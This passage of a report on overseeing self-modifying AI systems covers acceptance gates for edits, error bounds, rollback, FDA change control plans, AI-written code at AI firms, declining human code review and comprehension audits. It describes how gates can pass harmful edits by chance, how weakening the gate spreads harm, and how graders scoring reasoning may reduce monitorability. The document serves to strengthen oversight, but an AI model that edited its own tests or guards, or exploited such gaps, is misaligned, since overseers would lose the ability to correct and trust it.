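| Which cases did the tests cover, and how did the testers choose them? | An edit can break the property in a case that nobody tested. |
| What rule decided whether an edit passed? | A pass mark of 99 per cent tolerates known failures. |
| How many candidates did the system try? | With enough attempts, some useless edits pass by luck. |
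| Who, or what, could change the tests, the rule or the records? | An edit that weakens the gate affects every later decision. |
| Which version ran? | The running version may differ from the one that passed. |

If the first version had the property and the answers meet the other conditions for the induction over accepted edits, the overseer can conclude that the property still holds. If the tests were instead a fresh random sample and the rule accounted for the number of attempts, the overseer can put an upper bound on the probability that the gate accepted a bad edit. With weaker answers, the overseer knows only that the tests found no problem large enough for the rule to reject an edit.

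A list of accepted edits leaves out the rejected ones, so it is easy to overlook how many edits the system tried. Suppose a system has accepted 40 edits, and a useless edit has a 2 per cent chance of passing. If the system tried 45 candidates, probably no more than one or two of the 40 are useless edits that passed by chance, but if it tried 2,000, all 40 could be.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give an acceptance rule that includes this number. Let N be the largest number of comparisons between a candidate and the incumbent that the whole run allows, m the number of fresh test tasks in each round, and δ the error budget. The gate adopts a candidate only if its measured gain is more than:

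√(2 ln(N/δ)/m)

With 1,000 tasks per round and a budget of 0.05, the required gain is 11.8 percentage points for 50 comparisons and 15.2 points for 5,000. A measured gain of 13 points would be enough in the shorter run but not the longer one.

The required gain also rises if the evaluator is unreliable. If its score for each version can be wrong by up to 3 points, the candidate must gain another 6 points, and someone has to establish the 3-point limit through independent checks. The test tasks must also be new in every round. Wei and colleagues point out that Self-Harness, which rejects any edit that causes a regression, doesn't meet this condition because it reuses its regression tasks.

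An overseer can check these answers only if the system keeps records. For public services and clinical systems, Wei and colleagues recommend recording, for each decision, the evidence, the version of the rules used, and how those rules came to be accepted. Someone whose application was refused could then find out whether a recent change to the rules was responsible.

### Responding to a harmful edit

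If a system accepts a harmful edit, overseers can rerun the decision with the violating case included. This can show whether the acceptance rule, the tests or both were at fault, which matters because each fault needs a different repair.

After an acceptance failure, overseers should change the acceptance rule and review past decisions, because the old rule may have let through other harmful edits. If the gate used a 99 per cent pass mark for a prohibition, for example, they can search the records for every accepted edit that failed at least one test. This requires no new test runs, as long as the system stored the result of each test as well as the total score. If the review finds a faulty edit that was accepted months ago, later edits may have fixed it or come to depend on it, so overseers should test the current version before they decide what to undo.

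After a coverage failure, existing test results contain no evidence about the untested case, so overseers need to run new tests on every version that could still run, including the current version, any fallback version and any copy that another team has taken. Wei and colleagues warn that a shared library can spread a faulty procedure to teams with different permissions, and that recovery must also cover skills, memories and caches derived from that procedure.

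Suppose a system has accepted 200 edits and 12 of its versions can still run. After an acceptance failure, the team applies the new acceptance rule to the 200 stored sets of results. If a coverage failure leads the team to add 30 new tests, it runs them on each of the 12 versions, which takes 360 test runs. A team that responds to a coverage failure by raising the pass mark will reject more good edits and still miss the fault, because the existing tests don't cover it.

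OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a coverage failure that year involving a model trained for long tasks, although the model had not modified itself. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, changed the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. Because the company made several changes at once, this doesn't show how much the new evaluations contributed.

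A stricter requirement can also mean rechecking work already under way. When OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, it required stronger security for all work involving them. Many training and evaluation jobs then stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard.

An outside opinion can improve reviews of past decisions. During some training runs, OpenAI's automatic graders accidentally scored models' written reasoning, and OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring the models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

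### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for software that changes after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan describes:

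- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make;
- how it will develop, validate and implement them;
- what effects they are likely to have.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA therefore approves in advance the types of change and the method for accepting them. The manufacturer collects the evidence for each change and applies the acceptance rule.

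Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on new scans every three months. A retrained model can replace the current one only if it detects at least 92 per cent of strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans, in a test set that the manufacturer never uses for training.

A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Retraining the stroke model to look for tumours, or testing it on an easier set of scans, would fall outside this plan. In either case, the manufacturer would have to follow the ordinary rules for device changes, which may require a new submission.

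A plan like this settles the property, the test cases and the acceptance rule before the first edit, when nobody yet has a promising candidate to defend. It also lets the regulator look for gaps in test coverage. If all the test scans come from adults, for instance, reviewers can ask for children's scans before any retrained model reaches a hospital.

The plan for the stroke device would still have weaknesses. It doesn't limit how many retrained models the manufacturer may try on the same test set, so the manufacturer could train 50 and release one that passed by luck. The fixed minimum of 92 per cent limits bio-creep, the gradual decline that small permitted losses can cause, but a model that starts at 97 per cent could still lose five points.

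This approach suits changes that people can describe in advance, which is harder to do when a language model comes up with the edits. The plan for a self-modifying agent could instead specify which parts of itself the agent may edit. For example, it might allow any change to the date-formatting function that passes certain tests. Letting the agent edit its main prompt would be much harder to justify, because the change could affect everything the agent does.

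### What AI companies have delegated

AI models now write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

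Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Quantity still matters for oversight, since even code of little value needs checking because it can introduce a fault.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website if it had reviewed every earlier change. Those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so the estimate is evidence that automated review improves on those checks. The analysis doesn't show that automated review can replace people, because it leaves out bugs that human reviewers caught and Claude would have missed.

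*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the output. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Bodkin and colleagues also note that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding what they approve.

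These figures describe AI development in which people still decide which changes to accept. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that AI systems can't yet design and build their own successors without help.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a check at an earlier stage, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour and updates its learned policy many times during a run, so the requirement would control whether a long series of changes goes ahead.

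Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which a list of passed tests does not. OpenAI would apply safety cases to training as well as deployment. This could matter a great deal, because some recent incidents involved models that companies used only internally.

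OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, and it is still working on a framework. The proposal is therefore evidence of what OpenAI thinks developers should do, but it does not show that any training run has met the standard.

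### Code review at one company

The best data on whether human review keeps up with AI-written code come from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

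By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
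| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests overall. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that received a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment, which doubled for the typical reviewer while reviews with comments stayed flat.

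He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss defects that take longer to appear, and growth in new pull requests makes the share of reversals look smaller. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. It shows that human scrutiny of each change can decline quickly, but any resulting harm remains unmeasured.

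*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote pull requests with AI help, open-source projects closed most of them without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers may be using AI for review because the number of pull requests is growing.

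### Better checks or fewer permitted edits

People disagree about whether tests and human approval can keep pace with self-improving systems or whether overseers must limit what such systems may edit.

One argument for relying on automated tests and automated reviewers is that they can keep up with more edits by running on more computers. But human approval can be safe even when it is slow. If 1,000 edits arrive in a week and people can properly review only 200, the other 800 can wait while the incumbent keeps running, provided the incumbent has no fault.

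People can also check whether oversight is working by examining only some of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors select a piece of research or engineering work and question the people responsible for it. They must explain its design, its code and the decisions behind it without using AI to produce the answers. They get little notice of the meeting, so that they can't catch up on work they never understood. If they fail, the company pauses every release that depends on that work until they can explain it. Repeated failures can lead to rollbacks and the loss of the team's authority to release anything.

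If a quarter of all contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If the share is 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers stay the same however much code the company produces, which is a strong argument that this kind of oversight can keep pace with it.

Sampling is much less useful for rare harms. If one edit in 10,000 breaks a prohibition, 90 random audits have less than a 1 per cent chance of selecting it. The audits also don't require a team to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry generally understands, so the team could pass without knowing what a parameter update had changed. The audits are still a proposal, and nobody has shown that they prevent harmful edits.

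The case for limiting edits is strongest for prohibitions, because overseers need to examine a guard only once if the system cannot edit it, however much else the system changes. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping authorisation checks and emergency stops outside the parts that a system can edit. They add that a system must not gain the authority to use a capability by creating it. For example, an agent that writes a tool for paying invoices would still need someone to grant it permission to pay.

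The case for limiting what an edit can do is stronger if automated reviewers make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, because the limits still work when every reviewer has missed the fault. Separate teams of programmers can make the same error, and ten reviews by copies of one model may likewise provide little more assurance than one.

Such limits can also rule out useful edits, and they protect only what a fixed mechanism can check. They are hard to apply to AI research itself, because an edit to training code may involve no forbidden action and still give a future model a harmful tendency. Bodkin and colleagues note that such flaws may be impossible to detect, and that repairing them requires retraining the model.

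OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely, as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This position does not specify what evidence would show that it was safe, so the disagreement about checks remains unsettled.

Pressure to stop waiting for approval may be more dangerous than slow approval itself. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. They advise organisations to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. For the document agent, a company could accept edits to date formatting once they pass automated tests, but hold every edit to the payment tool until someone who understands it has approved it,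 however long the queue becomes.
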